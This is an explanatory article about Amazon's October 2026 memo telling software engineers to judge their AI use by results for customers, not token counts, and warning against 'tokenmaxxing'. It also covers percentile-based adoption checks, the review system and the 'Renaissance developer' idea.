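# Amazon's October 2026 guideline for software engineers and its warning against "tokenmaxxing"

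## What did Amazon announce, and what do the terms mean?

On 27 October 2026 Amazon published a memo to its software engineers about how artificial intelligence (AI) is changing their job. The memo accompanies a revised "role guideline", the internal document that sets out what Amazon expects of people in a given job. Terk Terkowitz, a vice president and Distinguished Engineer in Amazon's worldwide stores business, introduced the text in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (2026). Amazon's engineering leaders want engineers to learn and use AI, and want the company to judge their work by its effect on customers, the business and the team. They also warn against "tokenmaxxing", which means increasing AI use for its own sake or to look productive.

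### The memo and the guideline

The memo and the guideline are separate documents, though press coverage often treats them as one. Amazon published the memo on its corporate news site but does not appear to have released the internal guideline with it. Tilo (2026), in *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count*, distinguishes the two. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive*, by contrast, refers to updated guidelines that Amazon published on 27 October. Tech Times UK's *Amazon Warns Engineers Against 'Tokenmaxxing' as AI Usage Targets Risk Backfiring* (2026) attributes sentences from the memo to the guideline, including the statement that work which gains nothing from current AI tools is "a finding, not a failing".

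Amazon's own description of the guideline is short. According to Terkowitz, engineering leaders from across the company wrote it based on what they had observed of Amazon's most successful engineers. In the memo, the leaders say they chose to write about impact rather than define good AI practice, because any definition would probably look out of date within a year. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) likewise describes a revision that puts results for customers ahead of how much AI an engineer uses. These accounts give the principle behind the new text, but not the wording for each level of engineer or how far that wording differs from the previous version.

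On Amazon's page, Terkowitz signs the introduction, and the memo that follows is in the first person plural, on behalf of the company's senior engineers. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) attributes the memo's sentences to Terkowitz personally, which calls for caution. The memo opens with "Dear SDEs and SDMs" and had already gone to software engineers across Amazon.

Terkowitz also says Amazon made the memo public because it thinks its view of the engineer's job can serve as a model for its customers. Many of those customers buy AI services from Amazon, whose products include Kiro, a coding tool that its own engineers also use. The memo is therefore both a management document and a public statement by a company that sells AI, which is relevant when assessing its report that heavier AI use goes together with better results.

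### Who the memo addresses

Amazon calls its programmers software development engineers (SDEs) and their managers software development managers (SDMs), as Orosz (2022) explains in *Inside Amazon's Engineering Culture*. Orosz put the number of software engineers at Amazon at more than 35,000 in March 2022, so a change in what the company expects of SDEs affects many people.

Those expectations rise by level. Amazon has detailed role guidelines for every role and every level within it, according to *What a L5 SDE is expected in Amazon*, a personal essay that recounts a conversation with a newly hired engineer. A companion essay, *The thing about leveling*, separates the levels by the kind of problem an engineer can handle:

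- An SDE I solves clearly defined problems that have well-defined solutions. When something breaks, this engineer follows a runbook, a written set of steps for a known fault.
- An SDE II takes on somewhat ambiguous problems and adapts known solutions to fit them.
- An SDE III, or senior engineer, works on problems that nobody has defined well and whose solutions are not obvious.

The Pragmatic Engineer's *What is a Senior Software Engineer at Wise and Amazon?* places the SDE III close to what many other companies call a team lead. None of these distinctions depends on a programming language or tool. This is consistent with the memo, in which the leaders say Amazon has historically tried to keep particular technologies out of the SDE guidelines, even as cloud computing changed the work.

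Principal Engineers rank above senior engineers, at level 7 of Amazon's job scale, and Senior Principal Engineers are at level 8, according to Design Gurus, an interview-preparation firm. They are not managers in the usual sense. After an open house at Amazon's Seattle headquarters in October 2025, Olshansky wrote in *Inside Amazon's Engineering Culture* that a Senior Principal Engineer works out what needs doing and gets it done, alone or by enabling other people. In the same account, a director finds the resources and clears obstacles, and a vice president sets direction and makes the decisions that the company cannot easily reverse.

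Distinguished Engineers rank higher still, and Terkowitz is both a Distinguished Engineer and a vice president. ShiftMag's *Inside the AWS Hierarchy*, a guide to engineering levels at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud computing business, describes the highest-ranking engineers as setting technical standards and trying to anticipate changes in technology years ahead. The Senior Principal and Distinguished Engineers debated at length whether AI differs enough from earlier technologies to deserve a place in the guideline. The memo, which came out of that debate, gives the most senior technical staff's view of the job.

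### Leadership principles, reviews and promotion

Amazon also judges its staff against its leadership principles, 16 company values that apply far beyond engineering. Three matter most here. Customer Obsession means starting from what the customer needs. Frugality means getting more done with less. Invent and Simplify means finding new ideas and simpler ways of doing things. A fourth, Learn and Be Curious, is relevant to the advice to take up AI because the list's 2021 wording describes leaders as people who "are never done learning". The October revision did not change the principles, as Sina's *重磅｜亚马逊更新工程师标准，AI领导力也要升级* (2026) points out.

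The principles affect engineers' performance reviews and promotions. Fortune (2025) reported in July 2025 that Amazon was requiring managers of corporate staff to start weighing the principles in performance evaluations that quarter, formalizing what managers had already been expected to do. ShiftMag notes that technical ability alone does not earn an engineer a promotion at AWS, and a former Amazon employee on the careers site Taro advised an SDE II to demonstrate the principles at the standard of the level above. When the leaders write that tokenmaxxing is "at odds with frugality", they are therefore invoking a principle that counts in an engineer's review.

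Amazon also considers finished work in reviews. According to internal documents described in *Amazon demands proof of productivity from employees, asking for list of accomplishments* (Angelo, 2026), the company asks corporate staff for three to five accomplishments, with specific examples of what they delivered.

The role guideline describes what Amazon expects at each level, so it is a natural standard for judging whether someone is ready for the next one, but public accounts do not explain exactly how it is used in promotion decisions. Tilo observes that the leaders call it appropriate for engineers to use AI usage figures when thinking about their careers, but do not say whether the figures count in formal reviews or promotions.

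### Tokens and agents

The remaining terms are easiest to follow with an example. Suppose an online shop's checkout form rejects valid postcodes typed with a space, and an SDE has to fix the fault. The figures below are invented.

A **token** is the unit of text that a language model, the kind of AI behind coding assistants, reads and writes. A common word is usually one token, a rarer word may be several, and the brackets and punctuation in computer code also count. Providers measure usage by counting the tokens that go into the model and the tokens that come out. If the SDE gives an assistant the 3,000-token file containing the form and gets back a corrected passage of 200 tokens, the request has used 3,200 tokens.

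An **agent** is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools and calling a model repeatedly. Given the same fault, an agent might open the file, search the rest of the program for other postcode checks, change the code, run the tests, find that one fails and try again. This uses far more tokens, and the reason is mostly arithmetic. The model does not remember one call when the next begins, so the agent's software typically sends it the record of the work so far each time. Say that the first call contains 3,000 tokens and every step adds 1,000 to the record. Over 20 steps the model reads

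3,000 + 4,000 + 5,000 + … + 22,000 = 250,000 tokens.

That is nearly 80 times the count for the single request, not including anything the model writes. Providers often charge less for text that the model has recently processed, so the bill may not grow by the same factor. The token count is the same whether the extra tokens helped, for instance by letting the agent find the same fault in a second form, or achieved nothing because the agent spent 15 of its 20 steps repeating itself.

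Real agent projects are much larger than this. *How we built the agents that built AWS Emulator* (Goldberg, 2026) describes how thousands of agents wrote all the code for an Amazon product that imitates the company's cloud services on a developer's own computer. *From AI-Assisted to AI-Native* (Liguori, 2026), a conference talk, explains how teams at Amazon changed their daily routines so that agents could work independently for hours. An engineer who works this way can use a very large number of tokens while typing very little.

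### Input metrics, throughput metrics and outcomes

A manager who wants to know how well the postcode job went can measure it at several points. An **input metric** measures the effort or resources that went in. In the memo, the leaders give token usage and the adoption of AI tools as examples. For the postcode fault, the input metric could be the 250,000 tokens or the SDE's use of an AI tool that week.

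A **throughput metric** counts the work passing through the system, such as code changes and code reviews, in which a colleague checks a change before it goes live. The postcode fix might count as one change and one review, but an engineer could split it into four changes and collect four reviews, with no difference to the shop. Lines of code, another count the leaders criticise, has the same weakness. An 80-line fix scores higher than a two-line fix that does the same thing, and it leaves the team more code to maintain.

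The **outcome** is the work's effect on customers, the business or the team. In this example, people who type a space in their postcode can now place an order. The shop gains some sales it would have lost, and the team receives fewer complaints.

The leaders write that they would prefer to measure long-term outcomes, but that Amazon has sometimes used the other two kinds of metric because outcomes can arrive late and are hard to measure and to separate from everything else going on. If orders rise in the week after the postcode fix, the cause could be the fix, a sale or the approach of Christmas. A token count is available the same day for every engineer in the company.

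A summary of Liguori's talk cautions that counts of commits (saved changes to code), estimates of delivery time and the speed of deployment (the release of software into live use) all measure different results. The memo reports that input metrics have correlated well with "the outputs that matter", but "outputs" could mean the software that teams delivered or the benefit that customers got from it, which is much harder to show.

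### Where "tokenmaxxing" comes from

"Tokenmaxxing" joins "token" to "maxxing", internet slang for pursuing an activity to the fullest or optimising some part of one's life. Tech Times UK traces the word to that slang and reports that Dictionary.com made "maxxing" its 2026 word of the year. It is unclear who first applied it to tokens. The press was already using the term about Amazon more than five months before the memo. *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) used it in its headline on 12 May, and that month Amazon shut down KiroRank, an employee-built leaderboard that ranked staff by AI use. By October, Amazon's leaders could use the word in a parenthesis and expect engineers to know it.

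Heavy use counts as tokenmaxxing only when its purpose is to raise usage figures, and the figures don't show that purpose. An SDE who has an agent rewrite working code overnight to raise a weekly total is tokenmaxxing, but one whose agent uses 250,000 tokens on a difficult bug is doing ordinary work.

The general problem was already known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. It holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Amazon's engineering leaders warn of the same danger when metrics are "used as a target instead of a measure".

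## What does the memo ask of engineers and managers?

Amazon's leaders ask engineers to learn AI now and to report tasks it does not help with. They ask managers to use the tools themselves and to look closely at the teams that use AI least and most. They also explain why the new role guideline does not define good AI practice, and how far people at Amazon should trust AI usage figures.

### Why the guideline rests on results

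The leaders had to decide how much of the guideline to devote to AI. Earlier versions avoided naming technologies because Amazon runs many kinds of business and its software engineers do many kinds of work. The company kept to this for two decades, even as cloud computing, microservices (programs built as many small, separate services) and serverless computing (renting computing power without managing the machines behind it) arrived.

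The Senior Principal and Distinguished Engineers then debated whether AI was different from the earlier trends. They concluded that it is changing software engineering faster and more fundamentally, and that the change will last. They think it is still early and do not know what future best practices will be, but they are "certain" that AI will be central to them.

The leaders still decided against writing AI practice into the guideline, because they expect any definition to look out of date within a year and because an outdated standard can hold engineers back, a danger they describe as "freezing our engineering practices in amber". For example, a company that wrote its guideline when AI tools mainly completed single lines of code might have told engineers to check each suggestion before accepting the next. An engineer who now leaves an agent to work for hours could not follow that advice,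 but a manager could still mark the engineer down for ignoring it.

The leaders therefore looked for something that would stay the same. They quote a 2012 interview in which Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, told Werner Vogels, its chief technology officer, that people rarely asked him what would not change over the next ten years. Bezos thought this was the more important question. The leaders' answer for an SDE is the effect of the work on customers, the business and the team.

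This argument works well against a detailed definition of good AI practice, but less well against a general one. An instruction to learn AI and judge when it helps would probably not become outdated within a year, and the leaders give that instruction in the memo. Engineers are therefore expected to follow it however the guideline itself treats AI. Terkowitz has a different emphasis when he introduces the memo. He writes that Amazon's most prolific engineers have shown that using AI defines neither the job nor its output, and describes a "Renaissance Developer" who combines AI tools with human judgement and expertise.

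### Flawed measures that still correlate with output

The leaders acknowledge that a guideline based on results leaves open how a manager should measure a team's use of AI. They believe it is best "to measure, and be measured by, long-term outcomes". Because outcomes are slow to appear, Amazon has sometimes used input and throughput metrics instead.

The leaders call these metrics "deeply flawed", mainly because they are "disconnected from what matters". Setting targets for token use could raise costs, which conflicts with Frugality, and setting them for lines of code could make software more complicated, which conflicts with Invent and Simplify.

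To prevent this, the leaders rely on engineers' "strong ownership and focus on delivering results", which echoes two more leadership principles, Ownership and Deliver Results. This appeal to good character looks optimistic so soon after some employees ran agents on pointless tasks to climb the KiroRank leaderboard.

The leaders then defend the same metrics. They report that input metrics "correlate well with the outputs that matter" and expect this to continue "for some time". In the explanation Tilo quotes, they say that productivity and delivery are rising on "frontier teams", Amazon's name for the teams that have taken up AI most fully, while teams and individuals "not adopting AI or increasing output metrics" are "falling behind".

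This explanation adds little to the claim because its two parts, that heavy AI users tend to produce more and light users less, only restate the correlation between AI use and output. They do not establish the cause. Strong teams may take up new tools sooner, and a team building a new product may find more uses for an agent than one maintaining a 15-year-old billing system. If the "output metrics" include code changes, part of the correlation is also built in, because an agent that runs for longer usually changes more code. According to EconoTimes' *Amazon Reorients AI Metrics Around Customer and Business Outcomes* (2026), Amazon gave no figures for the frontier teams' gains.

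A measure can be both flawed and informative. Library hours may go together with good marks, and a tutor can reasonably notice a student who never goes. If the university starts awarding marks for library hours, students will sit there on their phones, and the hours will be a much weaker sign of who is studying. Likewise, Amazon's correlation is useful only while engineers have little reason to inflate their figures.

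The leaders weaken that condition themselves by writing that it is "appropriate" for engineers to use these input metrics, "with care and judgement", when thinking about their careers and their organisation's performance. An engineer who learns that a metric is relevant to their career has a reason to raise it. The leaders seem to see this arrangement as temporary, since they also write that Amazon will in time "find better metrics and set smarter goals", a line Osmonbekov quotes.

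### What engineers should do

Engineers who do not yet use AI should start using it in their daily work "as soon as possible". Those who already do should keep looking for better ways to work. The leaders warn that people who do not take the time to learn "risk being left behind".

Alongside this comes the memo's most widely quoted advice. When current AI tools do not benefit an engineer's work, the leaders want everyone to treat that as "a finding, not a failing". They ask the engineer to:

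- document why the tools do not help;
- share the explanation with other engineers;
- take it to their manager;
- look for a way round the problem.

The leaders want the kind of judgement people show when they can point to work that AI does "not yet help" and explain why.

An SDE who maintains payment software written in an unusual in-house language might give an agent ten routine faults and find that it fixes two. Checking its other attempts might take longer than doing the work by hand, because the agent has no documentation for the language and the tests take six hours to run. Reporting these findings is more useful to other engineers than the opinion that "AI is no good for our code." Someone may already have written documentation that an agent can read, or the manager may decide to pay for faster tests. If neither helps, the company knows not to expect savings there, and the next team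 does not have to repeat the trial.

The advice does not give anyone a permanent exemption. The words "current" and "yet" imply that the tools will improve, and the last step keeps the engineer working on the problem. The advice also puts more of the burden on people who don't use AI. An SDE who finds no benefit has to write an explanation and take it to a manager, while one who uses AI every day without benefit has no similar duty, although a manager may ask questions if the whole team's use is very high.

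The leaders also want engineers to get closer to customers. According to Sina's walk-through of the memo, they have found that engineers and managers who work closely with the product and the business tend to make better use of AI, including agents. As Amazon grew, some of them moved further from both, and the leaders write that they "want to reverse this trend". They ask engineers at every level to understand what customers need and where the product is going, and ask managers to help their teams build those connections.

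This instruction fits the rest of the memo's argument. When an agent can write much of the code, deciding what to build becomes a larger share of the job, and an engineer who has never heard a customer's complaint is poorly equipped to decide. It is also the instruction least tied to any particular tool, since an SDE could follow it without using any tokens.

### What managers should do

The leaders hold managers and senior technical staff responsible for making sure that their teams use AI effectively and that customers and the business benefit. They do not think anyone can do this from reports or presentations. In the passage that Sina reproduces, they say managers need to understand the technologies by "working with them hands-on rather than relying on what you hear".

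Under the guideline, a manager should have used AI tools to complete production work, meaning work on software in live use rather than a demonstration. The manager should also be able to describe one task where AI helped and one where it did not, and explain why in each case.

The second example is important for the "finding, not a failing" advice. A manager who has spent an afternoon correcting an agent's mistakes can better tell a well-founded report from an excuse than one who has only seen successful demonstrations, and may be less inclined to assume that the engineer did something wrong. The test cannot guarantee good judgement, though, because AI tools change quickly, and one success and one failure from early 2026 may be a poor guide by the end of the year.

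The leaders also connect AI with the principle Learn and Be Curious. They have observed that the managers who achieve the most with AI tend to spend time learning about it and to set aside time for their teams to do the same. That time comes out of other work, so managers can do this only if they are free to postpone something else.

### The percentile rule

The leaders' most specific advice on measurement is that managers focus on teams near the 10th and 90th percentiles of AI adoption. A tenth of teams fall below the 10th percentile, and a tenth are above the 90th. Managers should find out why teams near the 10th are not using AI effectively, and check whether heavy use by teams near the 90th is bringing matching gains in delivery.

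According to Sina, the leaders also quote Bezos's 2016 letter to shareholders, in which he wrote that good inventors and designers study many individual cases and do not rely only on survey averages. For AI, this means using the figures to choose which teams to visit and then learning about their work directly. A manager could not tell where to start from an average adoption rate of 75%.

Reports differ on whether the rule compares individuals or teams. Osmonbekov describes managers comparing the lowest and highest AI users on their own teams. Tilo and Sina both describe a comparison between teams, as does the Tom's Hardware text in Slashdot's *Amazon Finds 'Tokenmaxxing' Lacks Productivity Gains* (2026). The comparison between teams is better supported and makes more sense arithmetically. In a team of eight, the "lowest tenth" is less than one person, so the rule would single out whoever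 used AI least. A director with 60 teams could use it as the leaders describe.

Managers may not keep to this distinction in practice. The leaders write of both "teams and individuals" falling behind, and KiroRank showed that usage figures for individual employees were available. A manager with only one team could easily apply the rule to its members. Low use by a whole team suggests a problem with the tools or the type of work, but applying the rule to one engineer would shift the questions to that engineer.

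Some teams will always be in the lowest tenth, however well everyone uses AI. Amazon's retail division monitors AI use across more than 2,100 teams, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon is tracking AI adoption among 2,100+ retail engineering teams* (2026), which summarises a Business Insider report. About 210 teams would be in the lowest tenth if adoption ranged from 20% to 95%, and just as many would be there if every team improved until the range was 96% to 100%. In the second case, the difference between those teams and the rest may be a few engineers on holiday.

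A team can also drop into the lowest tenth without changing how it works. Suppose 70% of its engineers use AI each week, slightly above the typical team's 65%. If the other teams rise to 90% over the next six months, this team may end up near the bottom.

Adoption rates also vary more by chance in small teams. If every engineer has a 90% probability of using AI in a given week, a team of five will record adoption of 60% or less in about 8% of weeks, compared with fewer than one week in 2,000 for a team of 20. All five members of the small team will use AI in 59% of weeks, while all 20 members of the large team will do so in only 12%. Small teams will therefore appear too often at both the top and bottom of a weekly ranking. Using quarterly figures would reduce this effect.

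A low position is therefore a reason to ask questions, but it does not by itself show that a team is at fault. The leaders frame the rule as an inquiry, but they ask why low-ranking teams are not using AI effectively, which assumes that low use is ineffective use. The team with the unusual payment software might have tried the tools carefully, documented the result and gone back to working by hand. It would appear near the 10th percentile alongside teams that had never tried them. The table gives examples of what a manager might find and how to check it.

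| Position | Possible explanation | What the manager could check |
|---|---|---|
| Near the 10th percentile | Engineers have had no time to learn | Whether the team's schedule leaves room for it |
| Near the 10th percentile | The tools cannot read the team's code or systems | Whether an engineer from a heavy-use team gets the same result |
| Near the 10th percentile | The team tried AI and found no benefit | The written finding and the trials behind it |
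| Near the 90th percentile | AI is helping the team deliver | What reached customers over several months, and how well it worked |
| Near the 90th percentile | People are running agents to raise their figures | What the agents worked on, and whether anyone used the results |

The check near the 90th percentile is the leaders' main practical safeguard against tokenmaxxing, but it needs a sound measure of delivery. Counting code changes would not be enough, because an agent can produce plenty of them without doing anything useful. *How frontier teams are reinventing AI-native development*, an AWS article reposted by HKU SPACE, describes a surge in commits without a matching rise in features that reach customers. A manager needs to look at those features to judge whether heavy use is worthwhile, but such outcomes are slow to appear, which is why Amazon turned to input metrics.

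Managers who follow the rule may also look for tokenmaxxing in the wrong place, because adoption usually means the share of people who use AI, not how much they use it. If everyone on a team of eight asks an assistant one question a week, the team has 100% adoption and a tiny bill. Another team of eight might have only 25% adoption but a very large bill, because two members leave agents running every night. Only the first team would appear near the top of an adoption ranking, so a manager would have to rank teams by tokens or cost as well to find the second.

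### Will Amazon still judge engineers by their AI use?

Public accounts describe no formal rule that makes token use part of an engineer's rating. The memo leaves open whether usage figures count in formal reviews or promotions, so the most useful evidence is what is known about the review system.

Lutz (2025), in *Amazon has a new performance review system*, reports that managers give employees an "Overall Value" score by combining assessments of their performance, their potential and how well they demonstrate the leadership principles. The score affects pay rises, promotions and the chance of being put on a performance improvement plan. In this July 2025 account, AI use is not a separate part of the score, but it could still affect each of the three assessments.

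"Falling behind" could affect engineers most directly through their performance ratings. Lutz reports that Amazon sorts employees into five performance tiers and sets a fixed percentage for each. In such a system, an engineer's rating depends partly on how colleagues perform. If AI allows those colleagues to deliver more, an SDE who delivers as much as last year could receive a lower rating, even if the manager never looks at a token count. This would be consistent with the leaders' wish to judge people by results.

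Under Amazon's leadership principles, a manager might see enthusiastic use of AI as evidence of Learn and Be Curious, or see a large bill with nothing to show for it as a failure of Frugality. Only 5% of employees can receive the top "role model" grade for the principles, so managers have to make fine distinctions and may be tempted to rely on visible usage figures. Judgements of potential are vaguer. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, had already linked AI to employees' prospects in a June 2025 email, quoted in Fortune's *Andy Jassy prepares Amazon for an era of AI cost cutting* (2025). He wrote that people who embraced the technology would be "well-positioned to have high impact". He also said he expected AI to reduce the size of the corporate workforce.

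Managers also have their own reason to care about usage. According to Tilo, Amazon wants over 80% of its developers to use AI each week, and he does not report that the memo ended this target. The target is based on an input metric, which is what the leaders warn against. A manager whose group is at 78% has an incentive to persuade the remaining engineers to open the tool, even if they have found a good reason not to.

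Neely (2026), a consultant on technology and AI governance, puts the critics' case most clearly in *A finding, not a failing (Amazon)*, which sums up the conflict this way: "Negative findings are welcomed, and opt-outs are counted." Engineers will decide which is more likely to affect their careers. If they think it is the counting of opt-outs, they will share their doubts privately and report good news upwards, and the company's leaders will then manage AI using filtered evidence. Neely asks whether an engineer who reports a negative finding ends up in the percentile that managers are watching, and whether those managers can tell useful information from resistance to AI.

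In March 2026, Amazon workers told The Guardian that they found the company's tracking of their AI use demoralising. An Amazon spokesperson replied that the vast majority of teams reported getting a lot of value from the tools. Workers who already feel watched may not believe a reassuring sentence in a memo.

Amazon also has a reasonable case. The full effect of a piece of engineering may take years to appear, but the company has to decide on pay, promotion and staffing every year. If managers ignored usage, they might not notice a team that lacked access to a tool or had never had time to try it. The leaders also direct attention to heavy users as well as light ones, which a company interested only in raising usage would have little reason to do. Angelo reported in January 2026 that Amazon asks staff to list their accomplishments in reviews. An engineer criticized for a carefully documented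 finding can now point to a public statement from the company's most senior engineers. Neely accepts that somebody has to watch for low usage, and credits Amazon for being candid about the weakness of its metrics.

AI use will probably continue to affect how Amazon judges its engineers, mostly through what they deliver and their managers' impressions. The critics are right that the memo contains no safeguard for an engineer whose negative finding is unwelcome. One simple safeguard would be to record a team's documented findings beside its adoption rate, so that anyone who sees a low rate also sees the reason.

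### What the headlines got wrong

The leaders object to tokenmaxxing because it wastes money, but they present no measurement of it. They report that higher AI use in general goes together with more output, and that the heaviest adopters have become more productive. Some coverage, most clearly Slashdot's headline "Amazon Finds 'Tokenmaxxing' Lacks Productivity Gains", gave the impression that Amazon had tested heavy AI use and found that it did not work, but the leaders report no such finding.

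Many readers will take "tokenmaxxing" in the headline to mean heavy AI use in general. Slashdot's excerpt makes this more likely because it omits a passage near the start of the Tom's Hardware article, which explained that Amazon was not backing away from AI and quoted the leaders as certain of its central role. The headline could be defended as true by definition if the word covers only people who use AI just to raise their usage figures, since they are not trying to achieve anything else.

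Other headlines were closer to the text. *Amazon warns engineers just using more AI doesn't make them more productive* (Moore, 2026) fairly describes a warning rather than a discovery, but it omits the reported correlation. *Our most prolific engineers have demonstrated* (Kobie, 2026) focuses on the message that not every task needs AI. Tilo's headline gives both parts of the leaders' position, with Amazon admitting that the metrics are flawed but saying that they still count. Amazon was not telling its engineers to slow down. Bishop reports the new guideline together with the story of Velocity Labs, an AWS team that took an open-source AI model from concept to public release in less than a week.

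Some coverage makes a smaller error by softening the leaders' criticism of the metrics as "deeply flawed". The Tom's Hardware text on Slashdot says the metrics become flawed when they are disconnected from results, and EconoTimes says they are flawed as stand-alone measures of success. The leaders write that the metrics are flawed because they are disconnected from what matters, and they say this before discussing what happens when someone turns a metric into a target.

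### Amazon's interest as a seller of AI

Amazon offers the memo as a model for its customers and also sells them the kind of tools the memo is about. Platformer's *The CEO of AWS on why Amazon is hiring 11,000 interns* notes that AWS now sells agents that can write code and do other jobs. Parts of the memo closely resemble the company's marketing. In the article that HKU SPACE reposted, AWS writes that the gap between frontier teams and everyone else is "widening fast", and tells readers who want to build such a team that "we can show you how to get there". The memo's criticism of lines of code also appears in a blog post promoting AWS's coding tool. There, AWS complained that organisations had chased simple measures such as lines of code and story points, which estimate the size of a task.

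Amazon's leaders report a correlation between AI use and output, but this claim helps Amazon sell AI and the company has not published the data, so outsiders have good reason to wait for better evidence. The warning against tokenmaxxing is easier to believe because Amazon gives up some revenue when its AI customers use fewer tokens. The warning may still help its business in the long run, since customers who get a huge bill and no benefit may stop buying.

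## What is a "Renaissance developer"?

"Renaissance developer" is Amazon's name for a programmer who hands much of the coding to AI but supplies the judgement, understands the business and is responsible for the result. Werner Vogels, the company's chief technology officer, presented the idea in late 2025. Terkowitz used the term to introduce the memo in October 2026 and linked to Amazon's page on Vogels's predictions.

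### Vogels's argument from history

Brady (2025) reported the idea on 25 November 2025 in *Amazon CTO’s 2026 tech predictions include the dawn of the ‘renaissance developer’*. In his essay *Tech predictions for 2026 and beyond* (All Things Distributed, 2025), Vogels disputes the claim that AI will make programmers obsolete by recalling two earlier scares. Early programmers wrote assembly code, which spells out a processor's instructions one by one. They heard that compilers, which translate more readable languages into those instructions, would make them redundant. Instead, far more people began to write software. Operations engineers had the same fear about cloud computing in the 2000s, and Vogels writes that new companies and engineering roles followed.

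He added an example from Amazon on 4 December, in his last keynote at re:Invent, AWS's annual conference in Las Vegas. According to Kazuya's transcript, *AWS re:Invent 2025*, Amazon began splitting its single large program into separate services in the late 1990s. Each team then ran its own system, so engineers who had mainly written code also had to keep it working.

This history is a good reason to doubt that better tools will end the profession, but it is less reassuring for individual programmers. Vogels accepts that some skills will become obsolete. SiliconANGLE's *Amazon CTO Werner Vogels foresees rise of the ‘renaissance developer’* (2025) reports that he answered "Maybe" when asked whether AI will take a developer's job. Demand for software could also grow while the number of programmers falls, if each one produces much more.

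Another weakness of the comparison with compilers is that a compiler follows exact instructions, while people usually instruct an agent in ordinary language, which Vogels himself describes as ambiguous. The agent has to fill in whatever the request leaves out, including decisions a programmer used to make.

Some evidence suggests that the job is widening. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, Choudhuri (2026) surveyed 331 Microsoft developers about what AI lets them do that they could not do before. The most common theme was doing familiar work faster (45%). Other themes included work previously beyond the developer's reach (36.9%) and new kinds of work, such as building for and directing agents (12.4%). These are self-reports, and nobody checked how well the developers did the unfamiliar work.

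### The five qualities

In the keynote, Vogels named five qualities of a Renaissance developer:

- Curiosity means learning by experiment and accepting that some experiments will fail. An engineer who reads about a new database should also build something with it, because broken assumptions show how a system really behaves.
- Systems thinking means looking beyond the part in front of you. If an engineer changes how often a program retries a failed request, the load on other services changes too.
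- Communication means explaining a system clearly enough for other people to make decisions about it. Amazon's engineers divided the shop's home page into essential, important and optional parts, then discussed with the business how reliable each had to be. Availability of 99.99% allows about 53 minutes of downtime a year, and 99% allows more than three and a half days.
- Ownership means taking responsibility for quality, whoever or whatever wrote the code. A developer whose software breaks a healthcare rule cannot tell the regulator that the AI did it.
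- Being a polymath means combining deep knowledge of one field with a working knowledge of several others. A database specialist who also understands costs will make better design choices.

Vogels was most specific about AI when he discussed ownership. He expects developers to write less code and review more of it. Developers come to understand code as they write it, so when a model writes it for them, they have to work to understand it afterwards. Vogels uses the term "verification debt" for the gap that opens when models generate code faster than anyone can understand it.

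His remedy is what Amazon calls a mechanism, a routine that works even when good intentions are not enough. He told a story about a customer service agent who knew a caller would be returning a table, because about 70% of them came back damaged. Everyone at Amazon already wanted to prevent this, but nothing changed until the company gave agents a button that took a faulty product off sale. Vogels considers code review another mechanism and wants engineers to do more of it with one another.

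Terkowitz sums this up as a combination of AI tools, human judgement and domain expertise (knowledge of the field the software serves). The memo's advice overlaps with several of the five qualities. But its leaders trust "strong ownership" to stop people from chasing usage figures, and by Vogels's test that is only a good intention. The check on teams with very high or very low AI adoption comes closer to a mechanism.

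### From typing code to stating intent

Marc Brooker, a vice president and Distinguished Engineer at AWS, gave a more practical account of the changed job in a March 2026 interview with Software Engineering Radio. He described a team that spends 70% of its time building software and 30% on overhead. If AI doubles the speed of building, 100 hours of work become 65, with 35 for building and 30 for overhead, so overhead takes up nearly half of the total. At four times the speed, the total is 47.5 hours. Even if code were instant, the 30 hours of overhead would remain, so the team could work only a little over three times as fast as before unless it also changed how it handles overhead.

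Brooker thinks engineers should put more of their effort into specifications. A specification is a written description of what the software should do and what success looks like. Amazon's engineers had tried "vibe coding", in which a developer builds software one prompt at a time, and found that it worked well at first. As projects grew, a prompt for a new feature could undo earlier work because the AI had lost track of the old requirements. A specification keeps those requirements in one place. The process Brooker describes runs roughly as follows:

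1. The engineer works out who has the problem and what they need.
2. The engineer drafts a specification, with or without AI, and corrects it until it matches what they mean.
3. The engineer decides what kind of program to build and which programming language to use.
4. An agent writes the code and the tests from the specification, with the engineer checking progress at each step.
5. The team tries the result against the needs of customers and the business, revises the specification and repeats the cycle.

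His example is a driver, a connector that lets Java programs use Aurora DSQL, an AWS database. The specification might require every connection attempt to include an authorisation token. A human tester might try five or six cases, while a property-based test turns the requirement into a rule and automatically tries thousands or millions of combinations, looking for one that breaks it.

Such a test can check only what somebody has written down. For the faulty checkout form, the rule might be that the form accepts every valid UK postcode, with or without a space. The software could pass every test and still turn away customers in Ireland, because nobody mentioned them. To notice that omission, someone has to know the customers.

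A specification can also expose a mistake before it becomes code. Clare Liguori, who led the development of Kiro, told the re:Invent audience about adding alerts for when an agent needs the user's attention. Kiro drafted a design for an entirely new notification system inside the agent's code. The team spotted the problem in the draft and moved most of the work elsewhere. Liguori estimated that they finished in about half the time it would have taken without a specification.

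Brooker and Vogels differ on whether people should keep reading the code. Brooker expects engineers on many projects, though not all, to look at generated code as rarely as they now look at assembly, and to review the specification and tests instead. He values code review for improving design but is not very optimistic that it prevents bugs. Vogels calls review the point where "we bring human judgement back into the loop".

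Brooker has the better case for some kinds of bug. *Project C2* (Brooker, 2026) gives the example of Paxos, a method that lets several computers agree on a value. The steps of a single round between three machines can happen in more than 90,000 orders, too many for a person to consider. In Brooker's experience, even agents running the most advanced models cannot diagnose and fix the subtle faults that result. AWS therefore paired language models with automated reasoning, which uses mathematical logic to prove or disprove how a program behaves, and found more than 800 bugs in 22 popular open-source projects. The article is also an advertisement, since AWS is now opening the technique to selected customers.

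This does not settle the argument, because Vogels also wants reviewers to ask whether the code does what people intended. He expects machines to do more of the other checking. According to Amazon (2026), he predicts that companies will use agents to attack their software hundreds or thousands of times before release, leaving security experts to concentrate on questions that need human judgement.

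### How fast can a small team go?

Amazon's newest example of fast work is Velocity Labs, an AWS team that took an open-source AI model from idea to public release in less than a week. Bishop first made the team public in November 2026. Its speed is impressive but does not show how useful the model is, which matters more by the memo's standard.

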